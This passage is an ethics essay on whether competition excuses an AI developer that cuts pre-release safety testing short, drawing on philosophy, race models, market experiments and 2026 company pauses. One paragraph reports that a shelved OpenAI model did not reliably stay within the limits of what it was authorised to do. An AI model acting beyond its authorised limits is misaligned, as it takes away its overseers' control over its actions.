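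In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two evenly matched firms both pause while their technology is only slightly beyond what is safe, and race once it is far beyond. These results are calculated from assumptions and concern the pace of development rather than the length of pre-release tests, but they still count against treating the rival's 2 points as fixed. If waiting would have led the rival to be a little more careful, the harm from the early release was greater than 0.4.

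Glover doesn't think side effects always defeat the argument. A scientist with no influence, a large family and little hope of other work might do no harm by taking the job. In such cases Glover would accept the argument that it makes no difference over what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, that a lie may come into the world but not through me, though he thinks people should sometimes keep quiet about having accepted the argument. Green objects in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* that Glover neglects how conduct can act as a public rule that others may follow. A developer that publicly defends its release is in effect proposing such a rule.

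Courts don't always accept the argument either. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, any two of which would have exposed him to enough dust to cause his cancer. Each company can say that he would have fallen ill even without its mine, yet in some jurisdictions all five would be liable for failing to protect him. They offer this as an analogy for AI companies, not a prediction, but it suggests that "it would have happened anyway" can be true without being a sufficient defence.

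### Staying in the race to prevent something worse

The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* attacks the concept of marginal risk as a way of making unacceptable risks look reasonable. One reply was that nobody justifies work on artificial general intelligence by saying that it adds little risk, and that people do it because they think their contribution improves the odds of a good future. This is a lesser-evil argument, and it is more serious than the others because it can succeed even if the developer admits to its full 0.4 points of risk.

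The standard philosophical example comes from Bernard Williams. A visitor to a South American town finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and the soldiers offer to free the other nineteen if he shoots one himself. Glover thinks he should accept. But the visitor has only two options and has been told the consequences of each, whereas a developer usually has more options and has to guess at their consequences. Green thinks the visitor should also consider whether accepting would encourage others to use people in this way.

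Jewish leaders serving on wartime councils in German-occupied territory often argued sincerely that their cooperation was needed to prevent even worse suffering. Green accepts the moral logic of these arguments but says they usually turned out to be factually wrong. The councils' situation was incomparably worse than any company's, and they had far more reason to believe that they had no alternative. A developer that can sell its product only if such an argument succeeds should be more suspicious of that argument.

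Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, made it very hard to use a rival's conduct to justify weaker safety. Williams and colleagues report that the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent and AI would help to stop it. Even then, it would first consult governments. In October 2024 Anthropic adopted a broader clause, still in place in May 2025, which allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. It argued that it would then add little to the risk. This marginal-risk argument is much easier to satisfy than the lesser-evil argument behind the 2023 clause.

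A careful developer could make a good case for releasing a model early. Suppose it takes safety more seriously than its rivals, and uses its place at the frontier to study the most capable models, hire good safety researchers and advise governments on what is technically possible. Its rivals may copy its methods once it has shown that customers will accept them. If it delays a release by six weeks and loses its customers and investors, the leading models will all come from companies that care less about safety. Someone who cares only about public safety might then prefer the early release.

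There is some evidence that good practice spreads between developers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A developer piloted the first one that September, and METR now lists twelve developers that have one. But because the idea came from an outside organisation, its spread doesn't show that a developer had to be at the frontier to start it. Weaker terms may have spread too. Google DeepMind's policy began to take account of competitors in February 2025 and OpenAI's in April 2025, a few months after Anthropic broadened its own clause on competitors, though the dates alone don't prove that anyone copied.

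Cutting the tests adds 0.4 points of risk. To offset that, the developer's influence would have to reduce risk by at least 0.4 points, and the six-week wait would have to destroy that influence. If waiting carried a 5 per cent chance of losing its place at the frontier, keeping that place would have to reduce risk by 8 points, four times what the careless rival adds in a year. If the chance were 50 per cent, 0.8 points would be enough. Influence may outlast any single model, so the 8 points could be spread over ten years at 0.8 a year. But a developer that cuts its tests in every close race adds 0.4 points each time.

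The company would also need to show that nothing less dangerous would have kept it in the race. For example, it might have given the model to a few hundred vetted customers while the tests continued, or cut testing from eight weeks to four. The early release must also not damage the influence it was meant to protect, and a company that has just dropped six weeks of testing will find it harder to persuade others to do their own.

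*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) raises a further difficulty in discussing companies that might mistreat digital minds to stay ahead. If every company acts on its fear of the race, the race intensifies. The paper allows that this may not settle the matter, because the ethics of technological races are difficult. But it is harder for several companies to use the argument from competition at once, each naming the others as the danger, when their own actions add to the pressure.

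The most useful evidence would be an assessment, written before the release and preferably by people with nothing to gain from it, of the likely downsides of a delay and what the company's influence had achieved. Records of what happened after earlier delays would also help, as would examples of rivals that strengthened their tests because of something this developer did. Most developers could collect some of this evidence. If a company has never tried to, critics can reasonably doubt that it based its decision on the argument.

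Such evidence may justify only part of what a developer did. If four weeks of testing would have kept the company in the race, the chief executive was right to drop weeks five to eight but wrong to drop weeks three and four, and she still needs an excuse for dropping those two. If only an immediate release would have kept the company in the race, she was right to release and needs no excuse. Her investors' impatience and the company's finances then matter only as evidence of what would have happened if she had waited.

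## Is it a defence that everybody does it?

The chief executive could widen her defence from one careless rival to the whole industry. If every other leading developer now tests for about two weeks before a release, she can say that she only did what everybody does, and that her company was unusual in promising eight weeks.

"Everybody does it" can mean different things. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong gave his colleague Green a list of its uses while Green was writing *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* A developer might mean that the practice is harmless, that the rule against it no longer has force, that holding back would achieve nothing, that holding back would ruin the company, or that it is unfair to blame one company for what all of them do.

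### What the phrase can mean

If dozens of models have come out after two weeks of testing and none has caused a disaster, perhaps eight weeks was overcautious and the shorter test met the safety standard, but the record is only weak evidence of this if disasters are rare. Suppose, as before, that a model has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a year after two weeks of tests, and a 0.1 per cent chance after eight. If fifty models are on the market for a year after the short test, and their risks are independent, the chance that none causes a disaster is 0.995 to the power of fifty, or about 78 per cent. After the long test it is about 95 per cent. A year without a disaster is likely either way, so it should change an open-minded critic's view only a little.

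Some rules stop applying when people stop following them. Lovett (2025), in *The Fair Share Theory of Conventional Normativity*, contrasts London, where people queue for a crowded bus and it is wrong to jump the queue, with Rome, where they don't queue and the quickest get on. Developers may have conventions like this, perhaps about which results to publish on launch day, and a developer can drop one that nobody else follows. Testing for dangerous behaviour is different because the danger exists whether or not anyone tests for it.

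The idea that restraint is pointless has serious defenders. Johnson (2003), in *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons*, considers shared resources that people use up because nobody coordinates their use. He argues that no one can reasonably expect individual, voluntary restraint to save such a resource, so people have no duty to cut back fruitlessly by themselves, but they do have a duty to support a collective agreement that limits everyone. The philosopher Kurt Baier, whom Green quotes, reasoned that people hold back only to avert bad consequences, and have no reason to do so if the consequences will come anyway.

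Both arguments assume that one party's restraint prevents no harm. That may be true of a fisherman, because other boats will catch the fish he leaves, but it is false of a developer if finishing its last six weeks of tests would lower the risk from its own model. A developer that gave up restraint for Johnson's reasons would still have a duty to give real support to a common rule.

A developer that says restraint would have ruined it is describing the harm to itself, and its claim may be true however dangerous the release was. In a passage that Green cites, Hobbes held that a person need not follow the basic rules of peaceful conduct when no one else does and following them would bring about "his own certain ruin". He also held that people with enough assurance that others will follow the rules must follow them too. As Silver and Garofalo note, Kavka and, in a 2018 paper, Heath have applied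 Hobbes's view to companies.

If the chief executive complains that critics have singled her out, she isn't defending the release. A driver stopped by the police on a road full of speeding cars was still speeding. If critics condemned her and ignored four other developers that had done the same, they ought to criticise the others too, and she might fairly suspect their motives. She would have a stronger complaint against a regulator that forced her back to eight weeks and left her rivals alone for a year, since customers might move to the rivals and the public might be no safer. But that is a reason for the regulator to deal with the rivals quickly rather than let her carry on.

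### Green's five conditions

Green set out to say when a person may join in conduct that is common but undesirable, especially in business. He proposed five conditions, which he called prima facie, meaning that other considerations can outweigh them. In substance they are:

1. Refusing to join in would cause unavoidable harm to oneself, or to people for whom one is responsible.
2. Joining in would not itself do serious harm to others.
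3. Joining in would not encourage others to behave badly.
4. Refusing would not discourage others from the practice.
5. Refusing would unavoidably cause harm to other people.

Green calls harm "unavoidable" when a person could escape it only by accepting something worse. His example is a businessperson who would suffer hardship if she refused to join in, and who could escape that hardship only in ways that would put her out of business. A company that would go bankrupt simply by refusing presumably qualifies too. Green requires the options to be weighed reasonably and impartially, so a manager can't call a loss unavoidable just because she dislikes the alternatives.

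The conditions about encouraging and discouraging others come from Green's view of conduct as a public rule. He considers what would follow if people knew about the conduct, even when they don't. A developer that quietly drops six weeks of tests therefore can't argue that nobody will copy it because nobody noticed. He also insists that the last condition can't be applied alone, so even someone who joins in to spare other people has to consider these two.

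Green discusses the marketing of infant formula in poor countries, where mothers may have to mix the powder with unsafe water or may dilute it too much to save money. If a manufacturer's competitors all promote formula heavily to new mothers and it refuses to do the same, it will lose sales, perhaps unavoidably. But heavy promotion harms infants whose mothers would otherwise have breastfed, and their illnesses matter far more than the sales. Joining in would also show the few remaining cautious manufacturers that nobody holds back any more, whereas a large company that refused would give health ministries an example to cite. The company's best argument is that its rivals would sell to the same mothers with worse instructions. To rely on that, it would have to give better instructions, take customers from those rivals, and explain why it couldn't do this without the heavy promotion.

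Richard De George replied to Green in *Green and Everybody's Doing It* (1991). He begins by observing that people don't usually accept "everybody's doing it" as a moral justification, and that children try it on their parents without success. When Abraham asked God to spare Sodom and Gomorrah if ten just men could be found there, he didn't argue that anyone was just for doing what everyone else did.

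Green can accept this objection, which is a good one against anyone who thinks that numbers alone make conduct right. He thinks the popularity of a practice matters because it changes how much someone loses by refusing and whether anyone would follow a good example. *Everyone's Doing It* (Green, 1991) replies to De George with the case of Fotomat, taken from a financial accounting textbook. Accounting supports Green's view better than the example of Sodom does. If every company in an industry reports its profits generously, investors may learn to discount the figures, and a company that alone reports cautiously will look weaker than it is without leaving anyone better informed. People endangered by an AI model can't discount the risk in this way.

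Holley (1997), in *Breaking the Rules When Others Do*, examines three arguments for breaking a rule because other people break it. He rejects the appeal to self-defence, since stretching the idea to fit would turn it into a cumbersome weighing of harms. The appeal fits AI developers especially badly, because a developer that cuts its tests puts the public at risk, not the competitors it is responding to. Holley gives more credit to the argument that keeping a rule can demand too great a sacrifice, but says it needs an account of when a sacrifice is morally significant. He thinks it is a tempting mistake to look for that account by weighing the consequences of individual acts. He proposes instead that other people's behaviour sometimes helps to settle which rule is in force. That limits the defence to cases where the old rule no longer applies, so a developer that concedes the rule still applies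 can't use it.

### Whether the conditions really justify

Green calls an act that meets his conditions justified, and he seems to mean that the act isn't wrong. He even allows that people's responsibilities to others in a firm or community may sometimes make it their duty to join in, and then they would need no excuse.

Whether "everybody does it" is a defence depends largely on how much the practice harms others. If it does them little harm and refusing would cost a company a great deal, an impartial judge could well say that the company may join in. If the practice is dangerous, the losses the company would suffer by refusing may make its conduct understandable, but not right.

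The defence also isn't available to whoever starts a practice. Suppose ten developers all test for eight weeks. The first to cut its tests to two weeks can't say that everybody does it, so it acts wrongly. Once nine have cut, the tenth can say that refusing would put it at a serious disadvantage and influence nobody. But each of the other nine can then say the same about going back to eight weeks. If that were enough, all ten would be permitted to test for two weeks, even though any of them would have been wrong to cut first.

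Green could reply that "go along once everyone else does" is itself a bad public rule, because it protects any harmful practice that becomes common enough. That seems right to me, but it makes his conditions much harder to meet than they look. Johnson's duty suggests a compromise in which a company may go along with a mildly harmful practice only while working for an agreement to end it.

### What competition permits

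A company might answer that competition has its own morality and that outsiders are judging it by the wrong one. Heath defends a version of this in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, arguing that business ethicists have gone wrong by applying one standard to everything a company does. In his view, people are supposed to cooperate inside a firm but compete in the market, so a petrol-station owner can lower his prices without asking how he would feel if the station across the road did the same.

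Competition is bad for the competitors, and Heath thinks society permits it because other people gain. He compares training harder with taking steroids in athletics. If one runner does either, the others have to follow. Training usually improves the athletes' health and gives spectators better races, while steroids do serious damage in the long run. Markets can go wrong in the same way. In 1994 Hungarian paprika makers were improving the colour of their spice by adding ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead. The practice had become so common that officials ordered all the paprika in the country off the shelves and destroyed it.

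From this Heath draws the principle that companies should not exploit market failures, situations in which prices leave out some of the costs or one side of a sale knows much more than the other. He lists pollution and threats to safety among the costs that a company can push onto outsiders. He notes that a company which cuts corners this way pressures all its rivals to do the same.

Shortened testing can cut a cost or displace it. A developer that runs the same tests in two weeks, by hiring more testers or buying more computing power, has made a safe product more cheaply, and its rivals can't fairly complain if they must match it. A developer that skips most of the tests has passed the cost to whoever its model harms. The chief executive is doing the second, and she may also be exploiting her customers' ignorance, since they can't tell how long she tested and have only her promise of eight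 weeks to go by. Customers get a useful product sooner, and if they alone bore the risk and knew about it, she could present the early release as a bargain. But the victims of a cyberattack may never have used the model. Heath says that managers are usually the best judges of whether they are cutting a cost or displacing it. The chief executive could ask herself whether she would still release after two weeks if her company had to pay for every harm that the missing tests would have prevented.

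Heath disagrees with Green, arguing that other companies' misconduct provides "at best an excuse" and never a justification. He compares companies to athletes who refuse to play dirty against a dirty opponent and often lose as a result. He concedes that competitive pressure would probably stop any corporation from living up to all his principles in the near term, but holds that a company that falls short has still done wrong.

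Bailey (2014), in *Reconciling Traditional Morality and the Morality of Competition*, argues that Heath has not shown that competition has a separate morality, and that ordinary moral norms can accommodate competitive acts. Their disagreement matters more for price wars than for safety tests, because on either view a chief executive may not endanger bystanders for profit. Ordinary morality forbids it, and Heath rules it out by treating the danger as a displaced cost.

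Endörfer and Larue make a more worrying criticism in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*. They argue that Heath's approach doesn't rule out significant harms even in perfectly competitive markets. A market is efficient, in the sense they discuss, when nobody can gain unless someone else loses, and that can be true while some people suffer badly. So a developer that exploits no market failure might still have tested too little.

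### Laws that competitors break

The same defence comes up when companies break the law. In *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, Hughes imagines a widget market in which buyers care only about price. Every firm obeys a costly law until one large firm starts to break it and cuts its price by more than its competitors' profit margin. The others may be able to sue, lobby for stricter enforcement, organise a boycott or cut costs elsewhere. If none of that works, a firm that keeps obeying the law will probably fail.

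Hughes agrees that this is unfair but argues that firms must still obey laws that determine who has a right to what money and property, such as tax and overtime laws, even if obeying puts them out of business. Every firm needs other people to respect its property. A firm that evades tax because its competitors do is acting on the principle that people may break property rules to avoid being victims of unfairness. A shoplifter who believes the firm cheats on its taxes could steal from it on the same principle. The firm can't accept that, so it can't consistently act on the principle itself. Hughes makes an exception where obeying would put someone's life at risk by taking away their only possible livelihood, but a company's failure doesn't normally do that.

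Hughes extends the argument to safety regulations, because everyone needs to know what precautions they can expect from others. An AI developer relies on the electrician who wires its data centre to take proper care even if other electricians don't, so it would be odd for the developer to claim an exception for itself. By contrast, Hughes thinks that removal firms may sometimes ignore a one-hour parking limit once a competitor has started to, since a firm can do without perfectly fair parking.

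Hughes also explains that a law has really lapsed when people have replaced it with a custom. A pattern of behaviour counts as a custom only if the community at large, and not only the people who benefit, thinks it acceptable. In Shasta County, California, for example, ranchers followed their own norms, rather than state law, on who should build and maintain fences, and Hughes thinks they were right to do so. Another example is Italy, where, according to a 1977 case study, the tax authorities expected firms to understate their profits by 30 to 70 per cent, treated the tax return as an opening offer and sent back a much larger bill.

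By that measure, two-week testing would not become acceptable just because every developer did it. Developers would have to persuade the public that two weeks was enough. A company that publishes a safety policy is telling people to expect safeguards, so an industry that kept publishing such policies while quietly testing less would be breaking a norm it still professed. The chief executive's eight weeks were a promise, not a legal requirement, so Hughes's argument applies to her only by analogy. But her promise, like a safety regulation, led people to expect certain precautions.

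### Her release under Green's conditions

The case doesn't specify how much the company would have lost by waiting. She might have limited the loss, for example by offering discounts for six weeks. If every such step would have left the company worse off than bearing the loss, the loss was unavoidable in Green's sense, even if the company would easily have survived it. That test is easy to meet, and she may well meet it. She could add that her staff's jobs were at risk.

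She fails the condition on harm to others because, on the earlier figures, dropping six weeks of tests adds 40 expected deaths a year. She can't defend this by saying she will probably hurt nobody, since a company could say the same about almost any small chance of a catastrophe. A better argument would be that the last six weeks of testing never find anything. If records from earlier models supported this, and someone independent had checked them, she might meet the condition.

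She can still encourage a practice that everybody has already adopted, because developers that test for two weeks can cut to one, and new companies are still deciding how long to test. Her company was also the last leading developer still promising eight weeks. Once she breaks that promise, nobody can point to a developer that tests for longer and stays in business.

It is harder to say whether her refusal would have discouraged the others. This condition is met if no rival would have lengthened its tests because she kept to hers. She could easily have found out by publicly offering to keep to eight weeks if two or three rivals moved to four. A chief executive who never asked is only guessing when she says that nobody would have followed her.

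That leaves the harm that waiting would have done to people outside the company. Most customers would have had the inconvenience of using an older model or a rival's for six weeks. Her company's competitive position would count here only if keeping it prevented more harm than the early release added.

On these facts Green's conditions don't justify the release. If waiting would have bankrupted the company, she can still offer that as an excuse. The result would be different for a less important part of her promise. If the eight weeks had included a fortnight for public comments on the layout of the safety report, which no rival allowed and to which nobody had ever responded, she could have openly dropped it without putting anyone at risk. She could then offer the fact that nobody else does it as a justification.

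## How strong was the pressure?

Before critics accept that waiting would have ruined the chief executive's company, they need to find out how much the company would have lost. They also need to know whether she released early to avoid that loss. If the company was going to cut its tests anyway, it can't blame a rival that happened to launch the same month.

### What economic models predict

The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, as described by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), assumes that firms see being first to build artificial general intelligence as enormously valuable, and that unsafe development by any firm might cause a catastrophe that harms them all. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger share of its own into speed rather than safety, so the technology arrives sooner and the risk of catastrophe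 rises.

The model also has a critical number of firms, below which they can expect to gain from reaching the goal. Above it, they race even though they expect reaching the goal to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm values winning at 20 and a catastrophe at minus 100. If it stays out, its rivals' race carries a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, so its expected loss is 20. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 22 per cent, but it has a one-in-four chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. That chance of winning is worth 3.9 on average, which reduces its expected loss from 22 to 18.1. Joining is slightly better for the firm, although every firm would be better off if nobody raced.

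But this firm would lose only 1.9 by staying out. Even when no single company can stop a race, the race can put little pressure on each of them. An executive who says that competition made her company's release inevitable may therefore be wrong, even if a release somewhere in the industry was inevitable.

You can't tell how much pressure a company was under from its number of competitors, either. Polborn (2025), one of the same economists, found in an earlier paper, *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, that the danger is greatest with two rivals and that adding more makes everyone less reckless. Each player in his model decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but the chance of catastrophe depends on the player with the loosest restrictions. With many competitors, a small gain in strength is less likely to decide who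 wins. The benefit of loosening is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of players. This is 0.25 for two players, 0.22 for three and 0.09 for ten. The result holds when winning is worth fairly little compared with the harm a catastrophe would do.

The decisiveness of a small lead matters more in Polborn's model. If a slight advantage nearly always wins, everyone drops their restrictions as far as they can, even if they barely value the prize. The chief executive would therefore do better to give evidence of what a six-week lead is worth in her market than to list her competitors.

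Polborn also assumes that the danger depends only on the most reckless player. In his model, a single firm that holds back in a reckless field loses the contest without reducing the danger. This conclusion doesn't apply to the chief executive, because her untested model adds a risk of its own.

The strength of the pressure in these models also depends on what the firms care about. The firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* would find it easier to hold back if they gave any weight to losses to the rest of society. Part of the pressure a company feels may therefore come from its own indifference to the people it endangers, which does not excuse weaker safety.

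In Gan's model, a company is impatient and bears only part of the danger it creates. For these reasons alone, it would refuse a month's delay only if the delay cut the accumulated risk by less than 0.75 points. His racing companies refuse delays that would cut the risk by up to 8.3 points, and he attributes the difference to competition. But he gets 8.3 by assuming that racing companies spend half their computing power on research, then setting the strength of competition to match. The calculation shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, but it isn't evidence that competition is that strong. Gan calls the numbers a scenario, not estimates.

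Slowing down may also delay a company less than it fears. In Gan's model, a company that cuts the share of its computing power used for research from 50 to 25 per cent finishes in about 22 months instead of 18. Its total computing power keeps growing in the meantime, which makes up for much of the cut.

Competition sometimes rewards waiting. According to *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a first-mover advantage can lead firms to release too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But firms may also hold back so they can learn from a rival's experiments without taking the risks themselves. The chief executive could have spent her six weeks studying how the rival's model failed in public.

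Models of competition predict what a firm with certain aims would do in a certain kind of market. No one can use them to find out what the people in a particular meeting feared, or whether the fear was reasonable. Anyone citing such a model in their defence would first need to show that their market resembled it.

### Mice, money and "someone else will"

Experiments can test whether competition changes how people behave. In the best-known one, published by Armin Falk and Nora Szech in 2013, participants in Bonn could earn money by letting a mouse die. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir describe the design in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?* (2020). The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been killed, and the experimenters bought and looked after the ones that participants saved. Participants first watched a video of mice suffocating in gas. Some then chose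 alone between €10 and a mouse's life. Others bargained in pairs, as buyer and seller, over how to divide €20, and the mouse died if they agreed.

Of those who chose alone, 46 per cent sacrificed the mouse for money. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports that 72 per cent of sellers trading in pairs were willing to do so, and 76 per cent in a larger market of seven buyers and nine sellers, where they accepted €10 or less. In the University of Bonn press release *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Falk's explanation is that people in a market with many traders can tell themselves that if they don't trade, someone else will. Trading in a market made little difference when the goods had no moral significance. Szech's explanation is that nobody had any guilt to share or excuse.

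If the experiment measured the effect of markets correctly, about six in ten of the sellers who took the money in a market would probably have taken it anyway, since 46 per cent of participants took it without one. If any one of those sellers said "the market made me do it", the claim would more likely be false than true. The same doubt applies to a developer that blames competition for cutting its tests short but has often done so when no rival was about to launch.

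Bartling and colleagues doubt that the market caused any of the difference Falk and Szech found. Falk and Szech had compared people who decided once with people who traded over ten rounds, so the repetition might have caused it. In Zurich, Bartling and colleagues separated the effect of the market from that of repetition. Their participants could take up to 20 Swiss francs or have the experimenters give 60 francs to a charity for surgery on a leprosy patient in India. Some bargained in a market and others decided without one, either once or ten times. Of the 666 participants, 62 only judged how people would view taking the money, and all but one of them expected most others to call it inappropriate.

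The researchers found the same difference as Falk and Szech in the same comparison. But when they compared groups with the same number of rounds, repetition explained the difference and the market did not. Part of the reason may be that both teams scored people in the ten-round groups by the lowest price they accepted in any round, so someone who refused nine times and gave in once counted as having given in. An AI company that faces the same temptation at every release also has many chances to give in, and this repetition may be a bigger problem for it than competition.

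Bartling and Özdemir tested the "someone else will" excuse in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets*. The 2017 version reports that people did not use the excuse if a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Without such a norm, they were more inclined to act selfishly if another person would otherwise do so. The published version (2023) more cautiously concludes that the data are consistent with the possibility that a clear norm limits the excuse. Other experiments on the excuse have had less reassuring results. If the 2017 finding is right, though, published safety commitments help to establish a norm that makes the excuse harder to use, as well as binding the company that makes them.

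*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test. It asked independent research teams to each design an online experiment on whether competition affects moral behaviour, with a competitive group and a comparison group. Ninety-five teams submitted designs, and the organisers drew 50 at random, of which 45 were ready in time. In January 2022 they randomly assigned 18,123 participants to these designs, about 400 to each. The teams committed to their analyses in advance and the organisers counted every result, so nobody could leave out an inconvenient one.

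On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by 0.085 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.022 to 0.147). A randomly chosen participant from the competitive group would have behaved less morally than one from the other group about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if competition had no effect. The result was almost identical when the organisers analysed all the designs in the same way.

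The organisers estimate that the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.19, about twice the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs in ten. The teams also rated the quality of one another's designs, and evidence of harm appeared only in the lower-rated half. Each half had fewer participants than the full set, so a small effect in the higher-rated half may have gone undetected. Because results vary this much between designs, anyone who cites a single experiment to show that competition does or doesn't corrupt people has probably picked one that suits their argument.

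These results make it hard to claim that competition in general overwhelms people's moral judgement. They are much weaker evidence about a company that is about to fail. The participants stood to gain a few euros or francs, and none of them had staff to pay or investors to answer to. They also decided as individuals, whereas a release decision may pass through several committees. A chief executive facing bankruptcy could fairly object that no laboratory experiment has tested a situation like hers.

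### Vehicle inspectors in New York

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) is a field study of businesses with real money at stake. It examined 28 million vehicle emissions tests from 11,423 private garages licensed by New York State. A garage that illegally passes a car may win the driver's repair work for years. Because the state fixes the price of a test, garages can't attract drivers by charging less. Earlier studies from California, Mexico and New York estimated that inspectors fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed.

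Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Each extra competitor, up to the sixth, had a further but smaller effect. To rule out the possibility that garages with more competitors simply saw cleaner cars, Bennett and colleagues used a change in how cars were tested. From 2004, New York tested cars from 1996 onwards by reading their onboard computers, while older cars still had a tailpipe test, which mechanics can cheat much more easily. Competition made garages significantly more lenient with the older cars, which cleaner cars would not explain.

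This is better evidence than the experiments provide that competition can lead businesses to weaken safety checks. But garages whose customers were less likely to leave were also less likely to become lenient when competition increased. A developer with long contracts, or with customers who have built their own software around its model, is more like those garages. It can't excuse weaker safety by citing the pressure on a company whose users can switch in an afternoon.

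New garages were more lenient than established ones. They had few customers and poor odds of survival, and Bennett and colleagues find that they led the decline in standards rather than following rivals. A new company may therefore have stronger evidence than an established one that it faced ruin, but weaker evidence that rivals' misconduct forced it to cheat. An established company that copies a careless newcomer can blame the newcomer, but it is usually at less risk of failing.

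Drivers wanted the illegal service from garages and often knew what they were getting, whereas an AI company's customers mostly want a better model sooner and have no reason to want a poorly tested one. Some would pay for careful testing if they could see it. AI companies may therefore face less pressure to cut tests than the garages faced, but customers can see a release date more easily than the quality of a safety test.

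The study also can't show what any particular garage owner felt. An owner might have become lenient out of fear that the garage would close, or because it was an easy way to profit. Either motive would raise the pass rate, but only an owner who feared closing might have pressure as an excuse.

### What pausing cost OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2026 two leading AI developers paused some of their own work. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company's largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises.

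Both companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and two days later OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected customers. OpenAI's sales did not visibly suffer. The Business Times put them at more than $40 billion a year in mid-August (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, 2026), and Axios put them near $70 billion at the end of September (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). Axios relied on unnamed sources, and the two figures may not measure the same thing, so the growth is uncertain.

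Even an accurate revenue figure would be weak evidence of how much the pause hurt OpenAI. Customers in September were paying for models that OpenAI had already trained. If pausing hurt the company, the damage would appear later, when its next model came out after a rival's. A company's revenue can also rise while it loses share in a fast-growing market. The number of customers who chose a competitor because of the delay would be better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic also held back at about the same time, so each gave the other less of an advantage than it would have by pausing alone.

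OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the eight-week case, because the company had planned to release the model in October. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up the release date after its tests found a problem, while the chief executive's two weeks of tests found nothing alarming. OpenAI also already had Astra to sell, so it had far less to lose by shelving the new model than a company whose next model is its only good product.

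The 2026 pauses are therefore good evidence that a leading developer can slow down for a few weeks and survive. They don't show that it could manage a six-month pause, or that a small developer could manage two weeks. If OpenAI or Anthropic later says it couldn't take two weeks for tests, critics can ask what had changed since August 2026.

### Facts to ask for

Anyone who uses competitive pressure as an excuse should be able to answer the questions below, preferably with documents from before the release. The answers are necessary but not sufficient for judging whether the excuse is valid, which in criminal law depends partly on what a reasonably firm person would have done.

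1. What did the company expect to lose by waiting, and who made the estimate? A forecast that its finance staff wrote before the decision is worth more than one that its lawyers commissioned after the criticism.
2. Would the loss have closed the company, or only reduced its growth? Its cash, its monthly spending and the terms of its loans and investments should show how many weeks it could have waited.
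3. How many customers would have left for good? Records from earlier delays are the best guide, along with the length of customers' contracts and the difficulty of switching.
4. What did the company know about the rival's launch? A date that the rival had announced is different from a rumour, and a rumour is different from a guess that somebody must be about to launch.
5. Would it have cut the tests without the rival? Old schedules may show that it had planned two weeks before it heard about the launch, or that it had cut tests short in quieter months.
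6. What did it try first? Apart from a limited release or an offer to its rivals, it could have asked its investors for time.
7. What did it tell investors at the time? A company that described its lead as secure in a funding round will struggle to convince critics that a six-week delay would have ruined it.
8. Who objected, and what answer did they get? If the safety team asked for more time and the reply was about market share, the company was probably protecting its market share and not its survival.

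## Does the pressure amount to duress?

Duress is the main defence in criminal law for people who give in to pressure. It covers someone who commits a crime because of a serious threat that a reasonably firm person would not have resisted. Nobody has charged the chief executive in the eight-week case with a crime, so she can use the defence only as an analogy. It doesn't fit her case well, because courts usually excuse only people who feared for someone's life or safety, and a rival's launch threatens her company's sales.

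The Model Penal Code allows a duress defence for a person who yielded to unlawful force, or the threat of it, against himself or someone else, if "a person of reasonable firmness in his situation would have been unable to resist". The encyclopedia entry *Excuse* quotes this rule and mentions a chiropractor who said he filed false medical claims because a gangster would otherwise have killed him.

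In the leading English case, the House of Lords' *R v Hasan (Aytach)* (2005), Hasan admitted breaking into a house with a knife and trying to steal the contents of a safe. He said that a violent man named Sullivan, who had told him of three recent murders, had threatened to harm him and his family unless he did it. Sullivan had also sent along an accomplice who claimed to have a gun, he said. The trial judge told the jurors to ask whether Hasan genuinely believed that his family would be killed or seriously harmed, whether the threats would have driven a reasonable person of his age and background to do the same, whether he could have avoided the burglary without harm to his family, and whether he had knowingly put himself in a position where threats were likely. They convicted him, and he got nine years in prison. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Defences* (2018),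 cites the case for a stricter rule, that the defendant's belief in the threat must be reasonable as well as genuine.

### Threats, offers and dangerous situations

A threat has the form "do this, or else". As Hasan told it, Sullivan would harm his family only if he refused to burgle the house. The rival in the eight-week case demands nothing from the chief executive and will launch on the same day whether she tests for two weeks or eight.

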